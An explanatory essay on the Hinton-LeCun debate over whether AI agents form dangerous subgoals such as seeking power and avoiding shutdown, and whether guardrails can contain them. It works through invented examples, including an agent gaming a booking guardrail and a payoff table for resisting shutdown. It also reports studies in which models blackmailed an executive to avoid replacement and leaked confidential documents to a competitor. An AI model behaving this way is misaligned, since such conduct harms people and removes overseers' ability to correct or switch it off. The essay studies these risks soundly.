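# Hinton's reply to LeCun on AI agents and their goals

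## What Hinton and LeCun disagree about

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the computer scientists whose work led to today's artificial intelligence, disagree about whether people can keep control of AI systems that act on their own. LeCun argues that such systems will have only the goals their designers give them, and that designers can build them to stay within limits. Hinton replies that companies are building AI agents, which have to work out intermediate goals for themselves, and that gaining power and avoiding shutdown are useful intermediate goals for almost any task.

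### The two men

LeCun finished a doctorate in Paris in 1987 and then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton at the University of Toronto, according to the wiki article *Yann LeCun*. Both worked on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change as the program learns from examples. Most researchers in the field thought little of the idea at the time. LeCun moved to Bell Labs in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun*. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (Facebook, *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*). Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John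 Hopfield, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google after ten years, though Lambert's (2023) New Statesman profile dates his resignation to 31 March. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he explained that he was 75 and meant to retire anyway, but also wanted to speak freely about the "existential threat", the danger that AI displaces or destroys humanity. Newspapers often report that he quit in order to warn about AI.

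LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after five years as founding director of its research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers the technology behind today's chatbots a dead end, and that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is developing the alternative he recommends. This alternative depends on a "world model", the part of a system that predicts the results of its actions. Fortune (2025) described the aim as AI that plans complex actions, and put the valuation under discussion before the company's launch at roughly $3.5 billion.

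Both men have had a financial stake in the field. LeCun conceded in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent", and he now runs a company that stands to gain if people believe his design is better. Hinton has invested in Cohere, which builds language models, according to O'Brien (2023) in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. His known financial interest therefore conflicts with his warnings.

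### A chatbot and an agent book a trip

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help plan three days in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It suggests some flights and a few hotels, then does nothing more until the person types again. The person compares the prices, picks a hotel and enters the card number. A chatbot used this way is a tool, in the sense that it acts only when someone uses it and pursues nothing beyond the user's request.

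Now suppose the person connects the same LLM to a web browser, an email account and a payment card, and types, "Book me three days in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros." That request is the system's objective, the goal that people give it. (An objective can also be a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the total price.) A program prompts the LLM for the next step, carries it out, feeds the result back and repeats this until the trip is booked. The system checks the calendar for free dates and finds a cheap flight. The airline turns out to require an account, so the system opens one and fetches the confirmation code from the inbox. An AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and chooses the steps itself, as this one does, is called an AI agent. Opening the airline account is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that the system adopts because it helps to reach the objective.

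Most subgoals of this kind help only with booking a trip, but a few would help with nearly any job. A higher limit on the payment card, access to more accounts, and still being switched on tomorrow would all help an agent book the Lisbon trip, and they would equally help an agent buying office chairs. Subgoals that serve many different objectives are called instrumental subgoals, and Hinton's argument is about these. The example only illustrates the term. Hinton and LeCun disagree in part about whether a real agent would seek a higher card limit without being told to.

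The same LLM can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software and permissions that people put around it. Hobbyists were already experimenting with this in the spring of 2023. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* named two such projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which linked chatbots to other programs to string simple tasks together.

### The exchange of 2023

On 3 May 2023, the week his departure from Google became public, Hinton spoke by video to MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. His interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, raised an objection close to the one LeCun would make. Heaven suggested that a step seemed to be missing, in which smart machines somehow acquire motives of their own. Hinton called this a very good point. He said that evolution gave people goals they cannot easily turn off, such as avoiding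 injury and finding food, but that digital systems did not evolve and so have no such goals. If people can put the goals in, he said, "maybe it'll all be okay". But he worried that sooner or later someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A system with that ability, he thought, would quickly find that more control helps with its other goals.

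According to Brown's summary, Hinton also said that versions of the technology like ChatGPT could already do this. His claim is narrower in the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He said systems "almost have that already", meaning the versions of ChatGPT that call ChatGPT, which were early agents. So his warning was about agents more than chatbots from the start.

Heaven also asked why engineers could not build in guardrails, constraints that a system's actions must satisfy whatever its objective. Hinton asked him to imagine a two-year-old making rules for his father, who could probably follow them and still get what he wanted.

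LeCun first replied the same week, also to MIT Technology Review. According to AI Business, he rejected the idea that machines will dominate people "simply because they are smarter", and said that the most dominant humans are rarely the cleverest. On 13 June, at a Meta event in Paris, he told the BBC that the fear of takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun also argued at the event that an advanced AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that its builders would not build it if they found it unsafe. LeCun compared asking now how to make such an AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

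The off switch only partly answers Hinton's argument, because a machine that could not reach the switch might still persuade its operator not to use it. Hinton had said at EmTech that machines much cleverer than people, having read everything Machiavelli wrote, would be good at manipulation and so could get people to pull the levers for them.

LeCun told TIME that Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter than LeCun does, is more optimistic about how far they will go, and concluded from this that a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world". LeCun thought that plainly wrong. He argued that orangutans are clever but have no wish to dominate anyone, because that wish belongs to social species with hierarchies. Hinton had made a different argument at EmTech, where he granted that machines lack evolved drives and argued that the danger comes from what is useful for reaching other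 goals. But he did sometimes invite LeCun's reading. At the University of Toronto on 27 October, the university reported, he guessed that AIs "will take over" and that they would be far more intelligent than people, adding that he hoped he was wrong.

By the autumn the two were arguing in public posts. LeCun made light of the idea that an open-source Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, could take over, and Hinton replied by sarcastically proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too. Later in November, according to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, Hinton wrote that by rating the risk of takeover as tiny, LeCun was giving great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of many equally qualified experts. LeCun answered that those experts' assumptions were wrong.

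LeCun did not list the assumptions in that reply. They may have been the ones he criticized in a post from around the same time, quoted by VentureBeat, in which he faulted worried technology leaders for believing that AI will soon surpass people and that it will work much as today's LLMs do. Hinton's post was about how far one expert should defer to others and did not mention goals or subgoals. Marcus, a longtime critic of both men's approach to AI, wrote about one of these exchanges in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* and concluded that "There were no winners here." Hinton and LeCun seem to have remained friends. VentureBeat described a photograph LeCun had posted of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about good friends disagreeing on important things.

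Joshua Rothman's profile of Hinton, which The New Yorker published on 13 November 2023 and Scanlan later annotated for Nieman Storyboard, gives both men's positions, though neither names the other in the remarks it quotes on the danger of AI. In May, Hinton had feared that somebody would give machines the ability to create subgoals. He now made the stronger claim that a system needs that ability "to be effective", which would mean that anyone who wants a useful agent has to supply it. He added that one subgoal, getting more control, helps with almost all goals, and that nobody knows how to stop systems from wanting it. LeCun told Rothman that he was not scared of AI, that designing systems whose objectives align with ours would be "relatively easy", and that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. Rothman thought of the spiders at Hinton's cottage,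 which had covered the windows with webs without any desire to dominate.

### Common ground

Hinton and LeCun agree on more than the posts suggest. LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though he expected this to take many years, whereas Hinton had said in May that machines were already very close. Both think a machine could be intelligent without having evolved drives. Neither signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, although Bengio did. LeCun disagreed with its premise, and Hinton thought it naive to expect anyone to stop.

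They also agree that today's systems get their objectives from people. Hinton still held this view in September 2026, when Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted him saying that the main concern of current AIs is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". LeCun finds this reassuring, but Hinton sees it as the source of the problem, because a system bent on a goal will look for whatever helps achieve it.

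### Three questions

Since 2023, Hinton and LeCun have mostly answered each other through interviewers. In July 2025, for example, the journalist Nicholas Thompson put LeCun's views to Hinton in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. They often fail to address each other's points because they mix three questions: whether companies are building agents, whether agents form dangerous subgoals that nobody asked for, and whether guardrails can control those subgoals. Hinton's fear is justified only if the first two answers are yes and the third is no, so LeCun needs to be right about only one of them to rebut it.

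Hinton and LeCun disagree less than they seem to about whether agents are coming. In 2023 Hinton could point only to crude experiments, and the chatbots most people used did nothing until someone prompted them. But AMI Labs wants to build systems that plan complex actions, and a system that carries out such plans towards a goal is also an agent. LeCun rejects building agents out of LLMs. He would instead use what he calls objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to meet an objective subject to guardrails.

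There can be little dispute that agents form subgoals of some kind, since an agent that formed none could not book the trip to Lisbon. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the dangerous ones. LeCun's remarks about testosterone and orangutans concern a desire for power as an end in itself, so they don't answer Hinton's point that control is useful for reaching other goals. But Hinton's argument also has a gap, because a system won't necessarily seek control just because it would be useful. The agent may be able to book the trip within budget without any extra control, or its training may have taught it to leave the card limit alone. Hinton's recent wording allows for this. Ma reports him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to be rid of people. Bengio, the third laureate, thinks events have begun to supply evidence. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September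 2026), he wrote that agents in recent incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

Hinton and LeCun disagree most sharply about guardrails, and in 2023 each side had little more than an analogy. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is somewhat like designing laws for people, and less difficult than critics make out. He also claimed that, unlike people, who can break laws, a system could be unable "by construction" to produce an output that violates its guardrails. If so, the father in Hinton's analogy could not disobey the two-year-old's rules, but he could still look for something they failed to forbid.

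LeCun has kept to his position since. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported from Seoul on 12 October 2026 that he called AI takeover science fiction and said today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity. In an interview published earlier that month, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he also discussed the year's incidents with rogue agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised his explanation as leaky sandboxes, meaning failures in the closed computing environments that should keep a system's actions from reaching the outside world. A leak explains how an agent's actions could get out, but not why the agent took them, which Hinton's argument about subgoals tries to explain.

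## LeCun's case: AI that pursues only the objective it is given

LeCun and Hinton were going to debate the risks of AI in Geneva in July 2025, but the debate fell through. Nicholas Thompson interviewed them separately instead, LeCun by video on 8 July and Hinton the next day. Thompson told LeCun that he differed from Hinton in seeing limits to AI's intelligence and in thinking it highly unlikely that any AI system would act against its creator's interests. He asked LeCun where that confidence came from. LeCun's short answer, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), contains most of his case.

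### The argument

LeCun's case rests on the claim that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He had been making this claim for years but did not repeat it in Geneva. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes what appears to be LeCun dismissing as "preposterous" the idea that intelligent systems will inevitably want to take over, or will destroy humanity through negligence, because they "would have to be specifically designed to do so." That may be true of wanting to dominate, but it is less convincing about negligence, since a system can do damage because nobody thought to forbid it.

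If machines have no goals of their own, people have to supply them. "You give them an objective, they accomplish it," LeCun told Thompson. He said designers will add guardrails to these machines, and "by construction, they will have to abide by those guardrails". He means that the rules would be part of how the system chooses its actions. With an LLM, people state the objective in a prompt. LeCun called this "a very weak specification", because what an LLM does with a prompt depends entirely on its training.

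LeCun also expects to have time to get this right. He said that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" and that researchers will build something at the level of a rat or a cat first. He thought it would take at least five years just to be on a good path to human-level intelligence. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again said that progress would be gradual (Deepali, *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*, 2026). In April he told an audience at Brown University that five years was still the best case (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), so his earliest date had slipped by nine months.

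Gradual progress helps only if people use the time. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the real disagreement was about how much warning there will be, and how reliably companies like Meta would stop building if they had not found a way to make AI safe. LeCun's timetable is also for the kind of AI he wants to build. Meanwhile, companies are making agents out of LLMs, which he considers unsafe.

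### Why LeCun wants agents, but not LLM agents

LeCun wants to build a different kind of agent, but he told Thompson that LLMs are "certainly a useful tool" and that he uses them. He complained that a soundbite had distorted his view. He calls LLMs a dead end only as a route to human-level intelligence.

In *World Models*, his slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) contrasted two ways to build an agent. An LLM agent goes directly from a situation to an action, using what it learned from examples about which action tends to come next. A planning agent predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses among them. In LeCun's view, LLM agents have "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he told the audience at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

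LeCun had gone further that February, in a disagreement with Bengio. According to LeCun, Bengio told the summit in India that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, like idealized scientists, because goals could give them drives and desires. LeCun answered in a Facebook post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but wrote that this is "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite" of Bengio's approach, namely systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

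The two proposals are closer than that suggests. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared his proposed predictors to the laws of physics, which favour no particular outcome. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he acknowledged that there is demand for agents with goals, and said that a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails around them. LeCun's design also relies on a part that only predicts, the world model. Bengio is worried by what LeCun adds to it, which is an objective and a search for actions that achieve it.

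LeCun's diagnosis of LLMs is too simple, judging by his own account of how companies train them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he explained that people rate an LLM's outputs, or a computer checks them if they are programs or proofs, and training then adjusts the LLM to score higher. An LLM trained this way has learned from success as well as imitation. If it misbehaves as an agent, it may be copying something people wrote or doing what earned high scores. Only the first possibility fits LeCun's explanation.

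LeCun has also argued mathematically that LLMs cannot be controlled. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent. The formula treats every error as independent and final, but an LLM can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Later progress also counts against the argument. The Harvard slides list reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for. Two years later, at Brown, LeCun asked why AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table.

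### How objective-driven AI plans

LeCun proposed his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, and LeCun's Harvard slides divide it into parts. Applied to the trip to Lisbon, they would work roughly like this:

1. The system observes the current state of the world and combines it with what it remembers. The calendar has three free days in May, and there is no ticket yet.
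2. It proposes a sequence of actions, such as booking a certain flight and then a certain hotel.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to.
4. The system scores the predictions. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the objective, and guardrail costs measure how unsafe each state along the way would be.
5. The system searches for a sequence with a better score, and carries out the best one it finds.

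Engineers already use this procedure, called model predictive control, and LeCun traces the idea of a world model back to work on optimal control in the early 1960s. His own contribution is mainly a way for the system to learn the world model from video and other sensor data, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details of what a camera will see, such as the texture of a carpet, and it makes predictions within that representation. Because the future is still uncertain, the planner can consider several plausible outcomes and prepare for the worst or the average.

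In mathematical terms, the system solves a problem of this form:

choose the actions *a* that minimise *C*(*a*), subject to *gᵢ*(*a*) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*

Here *C*(*a*) is the task cost of the outcome that the world model predicts, and *gᵢ*(*a*) measures how far the predicted events would break guardrail *i*. The planner rejects any plan for which some *gᵢ*(*a*) is above zero, however low its task cost. Researchers commonly model safe planning as a constrained problem like this, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field. LeCun's own wording is less consistent. He told Thompson that the system must accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails", which matches the formula. In the Harvard slides, however, the guardrails are fixed cost terms that the planner minimises along with the task cost, so a large enough benefit could outweigh breaking one.

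For longer tasks, LeCun proposes hierarchical planning, in which a high-level plan sets targets for the levels below and guardrails apply at every level. His example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level uses a coarse measure, the distance to Paris, and its plan includes getting to an airport. Distance to the airport then becomes the objective of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi.

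According to the Brown slides, "Each level generates subgoals for the level below". LeCun's design therefore forms subgoals that no person specified, and he relies on guardrails that cover those subgoals to keep the system safe.

### Three ways to book a trip

Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon has one guardrail, which forbids it to use anyone's login without permission. The guardrail value *g* is the number of logins a plan uses without permission, and the task cost *C* is the plan's total price in euros. The numbers are invented.

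| Plan | *C* | *g* | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: use a colleague's staff-discount login, which the agent found in an old email | 610 | 1 | No |
| B: reserve all ten rooms in a small guesthouse, cancel them the night before, then rebook one at a last-minute discount | 680 | 0 | Yes |
| C: book an ordinary flight and hotel room | 790 | 0 | Yes |

Plan A is the cheapest, but the guardrail rules it out no matter how much money it would save. This is the strength of LeCun's proposal, because an agent that only tended to respect logins might make an exception for a large enough discount.

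The planner then chooses Plan B, and the guesthouse loses a night's income on nine rooms. The agent has kept to its guardrail and pursued only the objective it was given, with no aim of harming the guesthouse or dominating anyone. The plan went through because no guardrail covered other people's losses. The designers could add one that counts the rooms a plan reserves beyond those the traveller needs, but only after somebody had thought of the trick or fallen victim to it. With that guardrail, Plan B would have a value of 9 and the planner would move on to Plan C.

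*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes the general problem of systems gaming badly specified constraints, along with some partial remedies. A planner can treat its stated objective as an uncertain guide to what people want and act cautiously, or people can cap its spending and the number of tools it may use. These methods usually make the system less autonomous and less effective at its task.

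It also matters whether guardrails are strict limits or penalties. If the planner adds 50 euros to a plan's score for each borrowed login, Plan A scores 660 and the planner chooses it. The penalty would have to be more than 70 euros for the planner to choose Plan B, and a cheaper flight could make even that too small.

Even a strict limit applies only to what the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that the colleague has agreed to share the login, Plan A gets a guardrail value of 0 and passes. Abstract representations could cause a similar failure, because the guardrail can't check who owns a login if the representation leaves that out. LeCun's "by construction" therefore guarantees only that the chosen plan satisfies the rules somebody wrote, provided that the predictions are right.

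### The jetliner comparison

LeCun acknowledged to Thompson that designing the objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing intrinsically dangerous is "not a solved problem". He did not want to minimise its complexity, but he didn't think it infeasible. He then said that an AI system is about as likely to endanger at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. Jetliners are safe because engineers have worked on their reliability for decades, and he expects the same of AI.

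Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has little regulation or none. (The transcript prints this objection under LeCun's name.) LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to go through careful testing and get official authorisation, and that chatbots are not subject to such rules because the risk of major harm from them is small. He added that people had worried about LLMs for years, yet "the world has not ended".

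LeCun's answer covers medicine and cars, where regulators know what a product is for and can test it for that purpose. He gave no example of comparable checks on a general-purpose agent, which is what he proposes to build. The lack of disasters with chatbots is weak evidence that agents are safe, since a chatbot that only answers questions can do much less than an agent.

The comparison also sets the risk of one flight against the risk that *some* AI system harms somebody. If agents caused serious harm in one task in ten million, and people gave them a billion tasks a day, there would be about a hundred harmful incidents every day. These illustrative figures show that AI as a whole could be far more dangerous than a single flight even if each task were very safe. In a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun called it "extremely premature" to treat AI safety as unsolvable,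 and added that until there is a "semi credible design" people are "discussing the sex of angels". By the same reasoning, it is too early to put the risk on a par with flying.

LeCun told Thompson that the biggest danger from AI, at least in the short term, is that everything people read and watch will reach them through AI assistants from a handful of companies. This worries him more than takeover does. He wants open-source AI so that people can choose among assistants with different values and biases.

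### What the systems could do by late 2026

LeCun's approach has funding and some working components. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In the Brown slides, LeCun presented V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video, as a basis for planning a robot's actions. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reported that he told a Paris conference the V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in a video. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published on 29 October 2026, in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. The result supports LeCun's view that size isn't all that matters, but it isn't evidence about whether guardrails work.

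Planning is harder. Tech Times reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle showed that current models are still brittle. In a paper abstract on the website of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, Michael Psenka, Michael Rabbat and colleagues call planning with world models "challenging" because the number of possible plans is vast. A robot may also face conditions it never trained on, such as new lighting or an object lighter than expected. LeCun and three colleagues at New York University have developed a world model that responds to such surprises while it plans, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). This could also help guardrails, because they depend on the accuracy of the predictions they check.

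AMI Labs was not yet discussing product plans in September 2026. Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

There is less evidence on safety than on planning. LeCun's Brown slides present "controllable and safe" as an aim but give no results for guardrails. DINO-World, one of the planners he presented, searches for actions that bring a robot's predicted state close to a target state. His diagram of it includes a measure of distance to the target but no guardrail, so a success with this planner shows that it can reach a goal, but not that it can be prevented from doing so in a harmful way.

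Other researchers have started to study how world models fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), an October survey of risks, defences and evaluation methods, cites work on adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to mislead a model. It also cites work on backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger later, in world models for self-driving cars. An attack that changed the world model's predictions could get a dangerous plan past a guardrail without altering the guardrail.

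## Hinton's reply: agents must form their own subgoals

Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton on 9 July 2025 and told him what LeCun had said the day before. According to Thompson, LeCun thought that LLMs were a useful tool, that nothing could go very wrong with them, and that people "would have to design bad intention into them" before they acted against us. This is Thompson's paraphrase, although the Digital Watch transcript prints it under Hinton's name. LeCun had called LLMs a useful tool, but the remark about bad intention is closer to an old comment, quoted on LessWrong, that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over.

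Hinton answered the first point with an example, an LLM that had decided to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. Thompson then asked how a system could develop a bad intention that nobody had designed. Hinton replied that an agent has to create subgoals, and that some subgoals are dangerous even when the objective is harmless.

### "We'll build them to be obedient"

Hinton had summarised LeCun's view a month earlier on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he said LeCun thinks people will always be in control of these systems because people build them: "We'll build them to be obedient." He called this position extreme, along with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is confident that superhuman AI would wipe everyone out. Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told the podcast's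 host, Steven Bartlett, that this was a gut feeling. In his argument about subgoals, he is therefore disputing LeCun's certainty that AI won't take over, not trying to prove that it will.

Hinton had already explained why building something doesn't guarantee control over it. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm during Nobel week, he addressed the view that AI will be fine because we make it, without naming LeCun. He said that people write a program that tells a neural network how to learn, but the network then extracts its structure from data, and nobody programmed the result. He compared controlling such a system to bringing up a child. Parents can reward and punish, but they influence the child mainly through the behaviour they demonstrate.

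This is a good objection to anyone who expects an LLM to obey because engineers built it. It is weaker against LeCun's guardrails, which engineers would write themselves. But those guardrails rely on a world model, which is a neural network that learns from data, so part of Hinton's objection still applies to the model's predictions.

The two men also disagree about how capable today's systems are. In May 2024, in another interview transcribed by Digital Watch, Hinton agreed with Thompson that this was a main difference between him and LeCun. Hinton thought AI was already intelligent, while LeCun "thinks a cat's more intelligent." In July 2025 Thompson told Hinton that LeCun saw little to fear from systems that had no world model and couldn't plan. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all those respects and that LLMs were already very good at persuading people. Thompson also brought up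 a paper by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on the hardest logic puzzles. Hinton said that people give up on very hard problems too, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.

Later progress in AI reasoning has supported Hinton on that point. But the ability to reason well doesn't by itself give a system a reason to harm anyone, so Hinton needs his argument about subgoals to explain why it might.

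### From the airport to self-preservation

Hinton has tended to take it for granted that companies are building agents. When Bartlett described telling an agent to order drinks, which then arrived at the studio during the recording, Hinton was impressed but not surprised. At the end of 2025, he defined an agent as something that can do things in the world, including on the internet (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). His examples were an AI that buys things with your credit card and one that agrees with another AI on the best holiday for you. He called such systems "a lot more worrisome than AIs that just make suggestions".

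Hinton's argument about subgoals has hardly changed since 2024. He starts with the example of someone in Europe who asks an agent to get them to North America. The agent has to work out how to get them to an airport. Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that intelligent agents "have to have sub-goals like that", because they must be able to work on one part of a problem without considering everything else.

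Next, he argues that an agent able to create subgoals will notice that getting more power helps with nearly everything. In the 2024 version, the agent wants more control so that it can do more of what the user wants. Hinton said such a system might eventually work out that it could give "these silly humans what they want" without leaving them any control. People would then depend on its goodwill, and if it ever became a little more interested in itself than in them, "we'd be done for".

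By 2025 Hinton was also stressing that agents would try to survive. An agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In the July interview he started to call this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The correction matters because Hinton agrees with LeCun that machines lack evolved drives. He thinks an agent would work out that survival is a subgoal, like reaching the airport.

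LeCun has little reason to dispute the first step, that agents must form subgoals, because his own planner would form the subgoal of reaching an airport to get from New York to Paris. He relies on guardrails to rule out dangerous subgoals, and Hinton's argument so far doesn't include any. Hinton said in July that an agent would find more power helpful "other things being equal", but whether it then seeks more power depends on those other things.

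### When does it pay to resist?

Some invented numbers show how much depends on them. Suppose an agent is partway through a long task when it learns that its operator is about to switch it off. If it accepts the shutdown, there is still a probability of 0.2 that the task gets done, perhaps because the operator is slow. If it resists, the probability is 0.9. Count a finished task as worth 1 and an unfinished one as worth 0, and let *p* be the penalty that the agent attaches to resisting. Accepting is then worth 0.2 and resisting is worth 0.9 − *p*, so the agent resists if

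0.9 − *p* > 0.2, that is, if *p* < 0.7.

| Case | Accept | Resist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 0.9 | Resist |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Resist |
| Penalty of 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Accept |
| No penalty, but a successor would finish the task with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | Accept |

Hinton's conclusion follows for an agent that cares only about the task, as in the top row, and for one that dislikes resisting but not enough to refrain from it. The more the agent values finishing the task, the larger the penalty needed to stop it from resisting. If it values the finished task at 10, the penalty must be above 7. If the agent minds only being caught and has an even chance of getting away with it, the penalty for being caught must be twice as large.

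Other agents have little reason to resist. The agent in the bottom row aims to get the task finished, no matter who finishes it, so it hands over to the successor. An agent booking a three-day trip to Lisbon might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shut down before it finishes. Resisting could improve its chances of finishing by at most 0.001, and even a slight reluctance to disobey would outweigh that. The incentive is strong mainly for agents with long tasks, or for agents that know someone is going to turn them off.

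Hinton has accepted that training can supply the missing penalty. In 2024 Thompson imagined an all-powerful agent that gets him to the airport on time by tying his hands and throwing him into a car. Hinton thought this unlikely. He said that a very intelligent system should be able to avoid acting obviously against human interests, and that people should train it to care about those interests. He doubts that anyone knows how to do this reliably, but he doesn't think that every kind of training would lead to a drive for power.

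In LeCun's design, a strict guardrail against resisting shutdown would work like an unlimited penalty, but it is hard to define what counts as resisting. Hinton told Zhao that kill switches won't work because a much smarter AI would explain to the person in charge that, without the AI, the electricity would fail and people would starve. A rule against disabling the switch would still allow an agent to argue against its use. In the experiment Hinton cites most often, the agent resisted by sending an email.

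### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic published two versions of this experiment. The first was in its May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. The model, working as an assistant at a fictional company, read emails showing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. Hinton speaks of an engineer, so he seems to have this version in mind. A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a larger study of 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

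In the main scenario of the June study, an AI agent handles email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge. In one demonstration, its instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The agent learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells the agent to protect itself or to use the affair. The agent in the demonstration, an older Claude model, wrote to Johnson threatening to send evidence of the affair to his wife and the board unless he cancelled the shutdown.

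Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed him in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

The researchers also tested the threat of replacement separately from the conflict between the agent's assigned goal and the company's new direction, to find out which was responsible for the misbehaviour. When there was a threat but no conflict, with a replacement that would pursue the same goal, models still sometimes resorted to blackmail. In a related scenario with a conflict but no threat, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. When the researchers removed both, the misbehaviour essentially disappeared.

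The leaks fit Hinton's argument well, since the agents took a harmful step to serve the goal they had. The blackmail without a goal conflict fits less well. An agent that cared only about its task should have accepted a successor with the same goal, as in the bottom row of the table. Yet in the May version Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Perhaps the model didn't believe the emails. Or perhaps it wasn't reasoning about its task at all, and had picked up the idea of resisting replacement from human writing.

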